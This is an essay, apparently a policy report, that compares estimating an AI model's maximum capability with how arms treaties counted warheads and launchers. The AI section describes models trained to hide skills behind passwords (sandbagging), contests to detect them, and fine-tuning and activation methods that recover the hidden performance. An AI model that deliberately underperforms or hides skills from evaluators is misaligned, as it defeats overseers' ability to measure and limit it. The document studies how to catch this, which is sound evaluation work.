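Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts at $10 each produce one success, the cost per success is $100. If ten attempts at $20 each produce four, it falls to $50, and if ten at $40 each still produce only four, it rises back to $100. Spending more than $20 per attempt in this example mostly prolongs attempts that would fail anyway. Tracking this figure helps avoid waste, but an attacker who needs only one success may be willing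 to pay well above the lowest cost per success. A test meant to find the limit of a model's capability should therefore continue to the reference budget or until the curve is flat.

Chance also affects the result, since the same model, given the same prompt, can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. A companion protocol from METR (2024) therefore requires a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. If the 95% interval includes the limit, the tester either runs all the tasks again, with a correction for having looked at the results early, or treats the model as over the limit. METR wanted a small team to be able to finish the evaluation in about a month for a few million dollars.

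At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to make the model much better. METR suggests checking this by asking another team to look for one. If that team quickly raises the score, the first team stopped too early.

### From a minimum to an estimate of the maximum

Even a thorough test shows only the minimum a model could do, and how much this matters depends on who else might look for a better method. Redwood Research argues that 100 full-time contractors could reasonably stand in for lone terrorists, since the contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled. But no team could stand in for all the world's AI researchers, whose future methods will be available to everyone. If the weights are secure, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict the model if necessary. A developer who plans to publish the weights has to allow for future methods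 before doing so.

One way to do so is to add a margin. METR's protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person. The lowest level covers one to four minutes, and each level after that is four times as long. The tester averages the model's success rate within each level, adds the averages to get L, and converts the total into hours:

H = 4^L / 60

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none at higher levels, has L = 3.34 and H = 1.7 hours. The tester then raises this score to allow for further elicitation and compares the result with the limit. A margin of one level would raise H to 6.8 hours.

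AISI's results suggest that margins may need to be larger than that. Using a somewhat different measure, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the leading models complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have needed a sevenfold margin for the missing tokens, plus any allowance for better tools or fine-tuning. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a margin based on last year's models may be too small. Other subjects may need a smaller margin, since every model stopped improving within its usual budget on a test of health questions.

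Instead of using a margin, a tester can extend the curve. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the trend continued, the rate would reach about 48% at 500 million. The trend cannot continue forever, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, and AISI still regards predicting the results of runs with large token budgets from those with small ones as an open problem. Extending a curve over fine-tuning effort is even harder, because few studies have measured success rates over a wide range of effort.

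A model's attributed capability is the estimate of its best performance within the reference budget, and a limit could apply to that estimate. The estimate will always involve some judgement. Testers can narrow the range, but whoever sets the limit has to decide how large an error they can accept.

### Testing the methods on planted skills

When a method fails to bring out a skill, the tester cannot tell whether the method is weak or the model lacks the skill. Researchers therefore test the methods by hiding a skill in a model and checking which methods recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models, described earlier, for this purpose in 2024. The password restores the skill, so researchers can use it to measure how much skill there is to recover.

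Greenblatt and colleagues mostly used models of about 7 billion weights. In coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on correct answers restored nearly all the hidden performance, and four answers worked almost as well as 512. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred correct answers. Fine-tuning on answers from a mediocre model recovered only part of the skill, however many were used. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in coding but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

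Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills, and the other tried to identify which ones did. After 160 hours without training the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it got two right. Training worked much better than that score suggests. A single correct solution from the relevant test was enough to restore the full performance of both hiding models, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them and the researchers confirmed that result afterwards.

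Training also improved some honest models, in one case by 10 points on a science test. Some of that gain may be luck, because the team kept whichever stage of training scored best. The improvement is a false alarm for someone trying to catch a cheating developer, but any real improvement matters to someone enforcing a limit.

One of the hiding models underperformed only at hacking. Training it on other subjects did not raise its hacking score, but training it on one hacking solution raised the score by about 35 points. Giving it the password raised the score by only 13 points, well below what a small fine-tune could achieve. Training the models to stop refusing requests revealed no hidden skill and generally lowered their scores. A tester therefore has to train the model on the skill that the limit covers.

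### Changing the signals inside a model

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared the main methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using password-locked models and a tougher version with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing. They recommended fine-tuning and found that steering failed. Steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The tester finds a direction in which the activations differ between honest and hiding behaviour, then shifts them by a fixed amount in that direction.

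In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, revised that verdict. They set the activations to the honest value instead of pushing them towards it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and t* is the value along it when the model performs honestly. The middle term removes the current value, and the last term adds the honest one. In one small model, the value was about −28 when the model hid its skill and +68 when it used that skill. Performance stayed low until the value passed roughly +30 and then rose sharply, so a push that left the value below that point had almost no effect.

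Le and colleagues tested this method on multiple-choice questions with eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The method recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between locked and unlocked scores, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. On password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, the new method recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B and 44% for Gemma-2-9B. In coding, it recovered at least 92% for three models specialised for code but only 39% for a general one.

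These results overturn the 2025 conclusion for multiple-choice questions and weaken it for code, but the conclusion still holds for circuit-broken models. Le and colleagues built one such model, and neither their method nor fine-tuning worked on it. Their method seemed to work on another, from *The Elicitation Game*, when they checked only which answer the model picked. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the genuine recovery was 35%.

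The comparison with fine-tuning also overstates how well the new method would work in practice, because Le and colleagues mostly took the honest value from runs with the password, which a real tester would not have. Without the password, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance on questions about dangerous knowledge. A value taken from a model that had only been told to answer wrongly was useless on a password-locked model.

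In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues retrained only some of a model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another. They chose the heads that worked less closely with their usual group when the model was hiding a skill. They first tested this on four models of 20 to 70 billion weights that had instructions to answer wrongly. After the retraining, the models scored 64% to 77% on general knowledge questions, 1 to 7 points higher than with the best ordinary fine-tuning. This is an easy test, since a tester could just delete the instructions.

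Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, this time without the password. Their method scored about 52% on both, while ordinary fine-tuning scored between 18% and 39%. Fine-tuning may have done worse because the training examples came from a general knowledge test rather than the locked subject, which would fit the experience of Taylor and colleagues. But putting five solved examples in the prompt, with no training, scored 58% and 51%, about as good as Niyigaba and colleagues' more elaborate method.

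| Method | What the tester needs | Success with planted skills | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | A customer account | 51% and 58% accuracy on two locked models (Niyigaba and colleagues) | 27% and 28% on circuit-broken models |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Fine-tuning access and good answers | 90–103% of the hidden performance (Le and colleagues) | Training on the wrong subject (Taylor and colleagues) |
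| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning access and a way to check answers | Most of the hidden coding skill (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Mathematics, where right answers were too rare |
| Random noise in the weights | The weights | At most 3% (Le and colleagues) | Nearly everywhere |
| Setting activations to the honest value | The weights and examples of honest behaviour | 94–101% on multiple-choice questions (Le and colleagues) | Circuit-broken models; about 28% without the password |
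| Retraining selected attention heads | The weights and some correct answers | 52% accuracy on two locked models (Niyigaba and colleagues) | 39% on one circuit-broken model |

The percentages in the table are not all comparable, because Le and colleagues report the share of hidden performance recovered, while Niyigaba and colleagues report the share of questions answered correctly. No method was best in every case, so a tester should try several, starting with those that need the fewest resources, and use the highest score.

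### From planted skills to real models

A real model may fail to show a skill for reasons that depend on context in more complicated ways than a password lock does. Planted skills may also be unusually easy to bring out, because researchers typically train the model to perform well shortly before locking it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a related concern by training tiny models from scratch with the lock already in place. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards, though the amount was still small. A more capable model might also resist training meant to reveal a skill.

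The larger gap in the evidence is about skills a model lacks. With a password-locked model, testers can use the password to see how much hidden skill a method should recover, but they have no comparable way to see how much a model could learn from new data. Success with password-locked models is therefore weak evidence that a tester has found the most that a fine-tune could add, for example to a model whose developer filtered biology out of its training data.

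Planted skills are most useful for exposing weak methods. METR recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model and suggests a password-locked model as a further check. If a team cannot recover a skill that someone hid in a similar model, its failure to find one in the real model is weak evidence that none is there.

### How much testers miss in practice

Even well-equipped testers can fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests that allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. When it repeated the analysis with 50 million tokens, the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper. The lower token limit had made the models look both less capable and slower to improve.

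Academic studies have a more basic problem, which is that they typically test models weaker than the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models. They compared the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

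That figure relies on estimated test dates for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The audit measured which models researchers chose. It did not repeat any experiment to see whether a better model or better elicitation would change the result.

Gringras and Salahshoor found that, of the papers they could read in full on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. Yet they estimate that about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A published failure may therefore come from an old model with its reasoning switched off, so it is poor evidence that a current model is below a limit.

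## How did arms treaties count what a type of weapon could do?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain the model and test it again, but American and Soviet negotiators could not modify and test each other's missiles, which were in closed silos or submarines. They relied instead on counting rules, which set how much each item adds to the total that an agreement limits. Many of these rules used attribution, which counted every missile, launcher or bomber of a given type as the same fixed amount, whatever it carried at the time. In 2010 the United States and Russia agreed to replace attribution for missiles with a count of the warheads actually on them. This made the totals more accurate but left out a large unused capacity to carry more warheads.

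### Silos and warheads

The first intercontinental missiles carried one warhead each, so counting the missiles also counted the warheads. During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles that carried several. Such a missile releases a small platform with its own engine, called the "bus", which drops the warheads one after another on paths to different targets. Each warhead travels in a reentry vehicle, a cone-shaped container that protects it from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. Negotiators called these weapons MIRVs, short for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles.

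Satellites could photograph a silo but not the warheads inside it. In *The START Proposal*, a study for the US Congress, Lowenthal (1982) saw no sure way to count the warheads without physical inspection. The Soviet Union would probably have refused inspectors, and the United States might have too. A single inspection would also have been of little use, because crews could add warheads after the inspectors left. The first agreement on these weapons, in 1972, limited launchers (silos and submarine tubes), partly because each side could see the other's launchers.

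The United States could also follow Soviet flight tests with radar and other sensors and watch the reentry vehicles leave the bus. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Senate in 1979 that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before it was reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. So a state could hide what a particular missile carried much more easily than what its design could carry.

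### SALT II: one test counted for the whole type

The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, allowed each side up to 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles, no more than 820 of them on land. The US Senate never ratified it, but its counting rules shaped the treaties that followed.

Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, counted a missile as MIRVed if its type had ever flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if the type had also flown with one. If either side had developed and tested a launcher for MIRVed missiles, all its launchers of that type counted as launchers of MIRVed missiles, except those it used for tests and training. Lowenthal gives "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed" as the American slogan for this.

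The Soviet Union had tested its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles both with one reentry vehicle and with several, and the missile rule settled how to count them. That rule would not have been enough alone, because an observer who could not see into a silo could not tell whether it held one of these missiles or an older one. Under the launcher rule, the count did not depend on which missile was inside.

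SALT II barred both sides from testing or deploying an existing type of land-based missile with more reentry vehicles than the maximum already tested for that type, according to The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. An agreed list gave the figures, such as ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19 and seven for the American Minuteman III. The treaty did not cap the total number of warheads.

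Two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, show the drawback of the launcher rule. In autumn 1976, Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind that the United States associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Some held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, which was not MIRVed, but American intelligence had no hard evidence of how many held each. Soviet negotiators were ready to count all other launchers of the three new missiles but wanted these two fields treated as a special case. They said that more of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs than with them, which means at least 91 of the 180 if every launcher was loaded.

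The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, later gave way and agreed to put "all" the launchers at both fields under the limit of 820, according to a *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. He linked this to an American assurance that there would be no separate limit on heavy missiles within the 820. The treaty names the two fields and includes every launcher there.

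The Soviet Union thus used at least 91 of its 820 places, or 11%, for missiles that did not belong in the category. It also had a reason to replace them with SS-19s, since the silos already counted. An exemption would have required the United States to trust Soviet statements about what was in 180 silos that looked like the others.

### The cost of counting the maximum

A treaty that limits warheads must assign a number of warheads to each missile. In 1982, President Ronald Reagan proposed limiting each side to 5,000 missile warheads, with no more than 2,500 on land-based missiles. Lowenthal calculated the effect of counting each missile as carrying the most reentry vehicles ever tested on its type.

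The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles, which reportedly carried three warheads each but had flown with seven. Together they carried 1,650 warheads, but they would have counted as 3,850 if each missile were counted by the most warheads it had been tested to release. The Soviet SS-18 force carried about 2,108 warheads but would have counted as 4,312, because the Soviet Union had reportedly tested the missile in a way that would let it release 14, four more than the SALT II list gave it. Either type alone would have put its owner far over the limit of 2,500.

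Lowenthal saw two dangers in this rule. Both countries would have had to scrap so many missiles that either might be tempted to strike first at the other's few remaining targets. And each would have had a reason to load every missile to its tested maximum, because a half-empty missile counted the same as a full one. But without the rule, either side could easily have cheated by adding warheads, and the lower the overall limit, the fewer extra warheads it would take to upset the balance.

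### START I: a number for every missile

The 1991 START I treaty limited each side to a total of 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and to 6,000 attributed warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), each side counted the other's silos, submarine tubes and bombers, assumed that every launcher held a missile, and multiplied the count for each type by the number of warheads listed for that type.

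Under this method, a silo counted as loaded even when it was empty. Article III of the *START Treaty*, in the U.S. Department of State's text, counted a new silo once its builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after they began to dig if that came sooner. An existing silo counted until its owner destroyed it. The United States had emptied 50 silos of Peacekeeper missiles by 2005 and 50 of Minuteman IIIs by 2008, but all 100 continued to count until START I expired in 2009.

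The two governments declared a warhead count for each existing type in a memorandum attached to the treaty. The count was usually the maximum tested, with exceptions such as the Minuteman III, which counted as three warheads. That exception spared the United States much of the penalty that Lowenthal had calculated.

For each new type of missile, the treaty counted the maximum number of warheads that its owner had flight-tested on it. This gave states a reason to test a missile with fewer warheads than it could carry, much as a developer might test a model lightly to keep its score below a limit. The treaty had two safeguards against this.

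One rule covered rehearsals. A missile's bus can turn and steady itself as if to release a warhead without releasing anything, and engineers can learn much of what they need from this. START I therefore added each rehearsed release to the number of reentry vehicles released on the same flight. A missile that released four and rehearsed three more releases counted as having flown with seven. Decoy releases did not count if the procedure differed from the one for warheads.

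The other was the 40 percent rule, which set a minimum based on what the missile could lift:

N ≥ 0.4 × T / w, rounded down

N is the number of warheads attributed to the missile. T is its throw-weight, the load it can send towards a target, and w is the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle that its owner has tested on that type of missile. Throw-weight includes the bus and any decoys, so warheads can never make up all of it.

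Suppose a hypothetical missile has a throw-weight of 3,900 kg, and its owner has tested it with four warheads, the lightest weighing 200 kg. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 1,560 kg, and 1,560 / 200 = 7.8. The missile therefore counts as at least seven warheads, although nobody has seen it carry more than four. If its owner later tests it with nine, it counts as nine.

The 40 percent rule still took the warhead's weight from tests. If the owner had flown nothing lighter than 500 kg, the result would have been 3.12, and the missile would have counted as four because of the test. The rule also did not automatically cover a missile with a fundamentally new front section design. The two sides had to agree in a joint commission whether to apply it, and the tested maximum stood until they did. Each side could have no more than two such new types.

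Each side could check the attributed number mainly from outside. Pifer (2010) notes in *New START* that START I also barred both sides from encrypting most telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test. Inspectors could look at deployed missiles as well, but only to confirm that they carried no more warheads than the attributed number.

### Lowering an attributed number

Either side could take warheads off its missiles and have them count for less, a step known as downloading. The difficulty was that the owner could put the warheads back. Article III therefore limited how far and in what way each side could use this right:

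- It applied only to existing types, and the total reduction could not exceed 1,250 warheads at any one time.
- The United States could download the Minuteman III and two other types. The Soviet Union could take four warheads off each SS-N-18, a submarine missile, and could also download two other types.
- For those other types, the reduction could not exceed four warheads per missile or 500 in all.
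- Land-based missiles of one type with different attributed numbers could not share a base. Submarines that carried different versions of a missile could not use bases on the same ocean.

The most demanding condition required the owner to destroy the platform that holds the reentry vehicles and fit a new one. This applied to any reduction on the Minuteman III, and to reductions of more than two warheads per missile on the other types. For example, a country that wanted to reduce the count for a submarine missile from eight warheads to five would have to replace the platform on every such missile, and 100 missiles would use up 300 of the 500 warheads. If it reduced the count to six instead, it could keep the old platforms, with two empty places on each.

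Destroying the platform made a reduction slower and more expensive to reverse, though a state with the old drawings could presumably build the larger platform again. The treaty also discouraged countries from downloading missiles to make room for new ones. Once a country had downloaded one of its other land-based types, none of its new land-based missiles could count for more warheads than the lowest reduced number. For example, a country that cut one of those types to four warheads could not then introduce a new land-based missile with ten.

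### Bombers counted for less than they carried

START I counted some bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they could. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight but could carry up to 16. Any additional bomber of this type counted as one warhead for each long-range cruise missile it was equipped to carry. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles.

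These discounts were deliberate. Pifer explains that the United States had long argued for lenient treatment of bombers because they are slow, their commanders can recall them, and they have to get past air defences. These traits make bombers poor weapons for a surprise attack. The attributed number reflected both how much a weapon could carry and how dangerous the negotiators thought it was, and for bombers the perceived danger mattered more.

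By the end of the treaty, attribution overstated the missile forces. In July 2009 the treaty's rules attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which deployed about 2,200. They attributed almost 3,900 to Russia, which most analysts thought deployed 2,600 to 2,700. The United States had removed many more warheads than the rules on downloading recognised.

### New START: counting what was there

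New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. For missiles, it counted the reentry vehicles actually on them. The US Navy wanted to load its Trident II missiles with different numbers of warheads, and an attribution rule would have counted eight for each missile regardless of how many it carried. By then the two governments had also accepted inspections that had seemed unachievable in 1982. The Congressional Research Service adds that they were less worried than their predecessors about preventing every possible way to cheat.

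Arms treaties relied on declarations and spot checks instead of a full count of missiles. Each side declared its total and updated it every six months. Ten times a year, the other side could visit a base, receive a list of the warheads on each missile there, and choose one missile to check against the list. The side being inspected could not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose.

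Inspectors could expect to catch large-scale cheating quickly but might miss a small amount for some time. If one missile in five carried an extra warhead, ten random checks a year across the whole force would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of those missiles in the first year. If one in twenty did, the chance would be 40% in the first year and 79% over three years.

Bombers were still attributed one warhead each. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count would have found none. Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, criticised the rule in 2010. He calculated that it left out about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads. The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels base would count as 36 warheads even if hundreds were stored there. US officials said that they had wanted to count the real number, but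 that Russia would not allow inspections of the storage bunkers.

The table compares the two treaties.

| Weapon | Most warheads it could carry | Count under START I | Count under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident II missile loaded with four warheads | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| US bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles (among the first 150) | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Nuclear bomber without them | 16 or more | 1 | 1 |
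| Empty silo that the owner has not destroyed or disabled | As many as its missile | As if loaded | No warheads |

The Trident's latent capability is the four warheads that New START did not count. New START also did not require either side to destroy any warheads, so a country that took warheads off its missiles could store them for later. Its negotiators did limit each side to 800 launchers, including empty ones, partly to restrict how quickly either side could expand its force. They exempted bombers and submarine tubes that the owner had converted to carry only conventional weapons.

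Whether the uncounted capacity was a flaw depended on which country had it. Pifer regarded it as insurance for the United States, which could go from 1,550 warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 within months if Russia cheated. Kristensen thought it created a troubling disparity, since Russia's missiles were already nearly full. By 2026, however, several of Russia's land-based missiles were thought to carry fewer warheads than they could hold.

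Counting actual warheads also requires continued access. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped sharing data. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US State Department could not determine whether Russia stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads during 2024, and thought Russia might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. A type rule would have been easier to verify after the suspension, because the US could still count silos and submarines by satellite.

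### How many warheads could each side add?

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It was the eighth agreement of its kind since 1972 and the last still in force (Knox, 2026, *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*). Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, but the United States rejected the offer after the treaty lapsed. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

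In February, the Federation of American Scientists estimated in *The Aftermath* how many warheads each side could add to its existing missiles and bombers.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 800–900 in theory; 400–500 more realistically | 200–300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds |

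The American figure for land-based missiles would double the present force of 400 warheads. Each of the 400 missiles now carries one warhead, but about half could carry three, and the United States could also put missiles back into 50 empty silos. The lower figure for submarines reflects that the navy would probably leave some warhead places empty, because a crew whose missiles all carry eight warheads cannot launch a small attack.

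Bombers would be the quickest to load. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that loading would take hours or days for Russia's bombers, months for its submarines and several years for all its land-based missiles. Turning these figures into a breakout time, the time a state needs to go from a permitted position to a forbidden one, is a separate problem.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two sides' deployed arsenals could nearly double if both filled every available place, though it considers this highly unlikely. Kristensen and colleagues give a lower maximum for Russia, an increase of up to 60%, based on a 2023 calculation. Even that looks high beside their 2026 estimate that Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and about 810 more in storage, enough for an increase of 45% unless it builds new ones or brings back retired ones. The Washington Times (2026) reported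 in June that the United States has a larger reserve, with about 1,700 warheads deployed and 1,930 in reserve. The number of warheads in storage therefore limits a rapid expansion as much as the room on the missiles does, and neither START I nor New START limited how many could be stored.

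## What happened when only software or a removable part kept a weapon within a treaty?

START I and New START only had to settle how much a missile counted toward their limits if it carried four warheads instead of eight, since it was a nuclear missile either way. Other weapons fell outside a limit altogether because they lacked a part or program that their owner could install. The SALT II negotiators exempted such bombers only if the feature that kept them from performing the restricted mission was visible to satellites. In two later disputes, over American missile defence sites in Europe and American submarines and bombers, the decisive difference was not visible, and Russia never accepted it as sufficient. Export controls have dealt with locked functions more directly, by disregarding some limits on what a product can do and controlling the keys that remove others.

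### Differences that a satellite could see

SALT II counted every aircraft of a listed bomber type as a heavy bomber, including the Soviet Myasishchev, which Americans called the Bison. The Soviet Union used 31 Bisons as tankers to refuel other planes in flight, but a tanker built on a bomber's airframe looks much like the bomber.

The SALT II text published by the Federation of American Scientists exempted an aircraft only if it had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to verify these differences by national technical means, which are satellites, radars and other equipment operated from outside the territory being observed. The Soviet Union was to give all 31 tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force.

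The test had two parts because neither was enough alone. If the Soviet Union had painted a white stripe on each tanker, American satellites could have counted the stripes, but an aircraft with a working bomb bay could still have dropped bombs. Removing the bomb-release wiring would have prevented that, but satellites could not have seen that the wiring was gone or noticed when someone put it back. Replacing the bomb-bay doors with a fixed panel would satisfy both parts. It would also give some warning of a reversal, because rebuilding the bay takes time in a workshop and changes how the aircraft looks from above.

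SALT II accepted a weaker test within the bomber force. A B-52 did not count as a carrier of long-range cruise missiles if it had "externally observable" differences from the B-52s that carried them, even if those differences had nothing to do with the missiles. The US Air Force therefore fitted the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles with a curved fairing where the wing meets the fuselage, solely to identify them. The weaker test may have seemed tolerable because every B-52 already counted as a heavy bomber, so cheating would have affected a sublimit but not the main total.

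The negotiators dropped the test for one aircraft, the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting version of the Tupolev-95 bomber. The two sides agreed to treat it as a different type from the bomber in its existing configuration, and added that this set no precedent for other aircraft.

The stricter rule depended on photographs, which can't show a software change, so no such change could have qualified for an exemption.

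### Aegis Ashore

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, along with their launchers. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from sea, so American warships kept the Tomahawk cruise missile. They fire it from the Mark 41 Vertical Launching System, a block of upright cells that can hold several kinds of missile.

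The United States later put Mark 41 launchers on land in Romania and Poland as part of Aegis Ashore, a system that fires SM-3 interceptors at incoming ballistic missiles. Russia objected that the sites violated the INF Treaty because launchers that fire Tomahawks from ships could also fire them from the ground.

The State Department replied in December 2017 that Aegis Ashore had no such capability. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, the department said the system lacked the software, fire-control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch offensive missiles such as the Tomahawk.

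The Federation of American Scientists read Article VII of the treaty to mean that a launcher violated the treaty only if it had launched a prohibited missile from the ground, regardless of what it might be able to launch. No Mark 41 did so while the treaty was in force, so on this reading Russia's legal claim failed. If either side had tested one launcher in this way, the article would have treated all launchers of that type as tested.

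The text thus favoured the United States, and the rule behind it was sensible because both sides can observe a launch. If capability alone had been enough, either side could have challenged almost any large launcher that accepts more than one kind of missile. The list of missing equipment also went well beyond a single software setting.

Russia had the stronger practical argument. It could see the launch cells, and they were the same type that fires Tomahawks at sea. Everything on the American list could fit inside a building, where a satellite could not confirm its absence or see it arrive. INF inspections had ended in 2001, so Russia could rely only on an American promise. The United States could not have settled the matter by making the cells too short for a Tomahawk, because the SM-3 interceptors they needed to hold are slightly longer.

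The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, saying that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the ban. On 18 August it launched a Tomahawk from a Mark 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, California. The missile flew more than 500 km and hit its target, according to Willett's *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*. Russia's deputy foreign minister called the test regrettable.

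The Federation of American Scientists did not see the interval of only 16 days as a sign of earlier cheating. The test combined an existing missile with an existing launcher, which the Pentagon appeared to have bolted to a trailer. Officials had announced the plan in March, so preparation could have taken five months or more.

The launch proved that a Mark 41 can fire a Tomahawk from land. It did not prove that the sites in Romania and Poland could, since the test team could bring whatever software and control equipment it needed. But it showed that the launcher itself was no obstacle, and that the American assurance depended entirely on the sites lacking equipment that someone could add.

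In early 2022 the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites, in return for similar access to two Russian missile bases. The Spanish newspaper El País published the written offer. Such visits would have shown that the missiles were absent, which is easier to check than whether a site could fire them. Russia invaded Ukraine within weeks, and the visits never took place. The Federation of American Scientists had already suggested in 2019 that no amount of openness might satisfy President Vladimir Putin, because he seemed to object mainly to having any missile defences in Europe.

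### The Trident tubes and the B-52s

Under New START's exemption for converted weapons, the United States stopped counting 56 submarine tubes and 41 bombers.

Each of the 14 Ohio-class submarines has 24 tubes for Trident missiles. Gas from a generator in the launch system pushes a Trident out of the submarine before the missile's engine ignites. On each submarine, the navy removed the gas generators from four tubes and bolted the hatches shut, but did not change the size of the tubes.

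The air force's changes to its B-52H bombers were smaller still. *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, quotes a 2018 Russian letter that describes them. Technicians removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons by code, along with its connection box, and mounted a plate to block a replacement. They also took off cable connectors and capped the loose wires.

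In February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed. Counting the converted ones would have brought the total to nearly 900. Russia said at the time that it could not confirm the conversions, and its objections grew stronger over the years. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that by February 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry was accusing the United States of a "material breach".

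Russia's main complaint was that the United States could undo the changes. The treaty did not expressly forbid reversible changes. Its protocol required a conversion to make the weapon incapable of nuclear use in a way that the other side could confirm. If the result was ambiguous, the converting side had to give a demonstration, but the text did not require the demonstration to convince the other side.

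For submarine tubes, the protocol's procedures included reducing the tube's height or diameter until it was too small for the owner's smallest submarine missile, and removing the gas generator. The United States chose to remove the gas generator, which is much easier to reverse than shrinking the tube.

New START's negotiators had reasons to allow cheap methods. The Congressional Research Service describes the treaty's provisions as far less demanding than START I's and says they gave both countries more freedom in how to reduce their forces. Russia had reportedly complained about the cost of the older procedures.

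The American defence relied on inspection. The State Department said that it had exhibited the converted tubes and bombers and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. On this view a conversion need not be permanent, because returning inspectors would find a tube that the navy had reopened. The argument holds only while inspections continue, whereas a narrowed tube would stay narrow without them. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, so it bears much of the blame for losing the access that would have answered its own complaint.

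The bombers were harder to check than the tubes. According to TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*, Russian inspectors had seen the first converted B-52H by the end of 2015, but Russia argued that it could not reliably verify the other 40. TWZ notes that a pair of antennas on the rear fuselage now makes the nuclear-capable B-52s easy to recognise. The antennas help an observer tell the aircraft apart, as the fairings did in the SALT II era, but the parts that the air force removed to convert the other bombers are inside.

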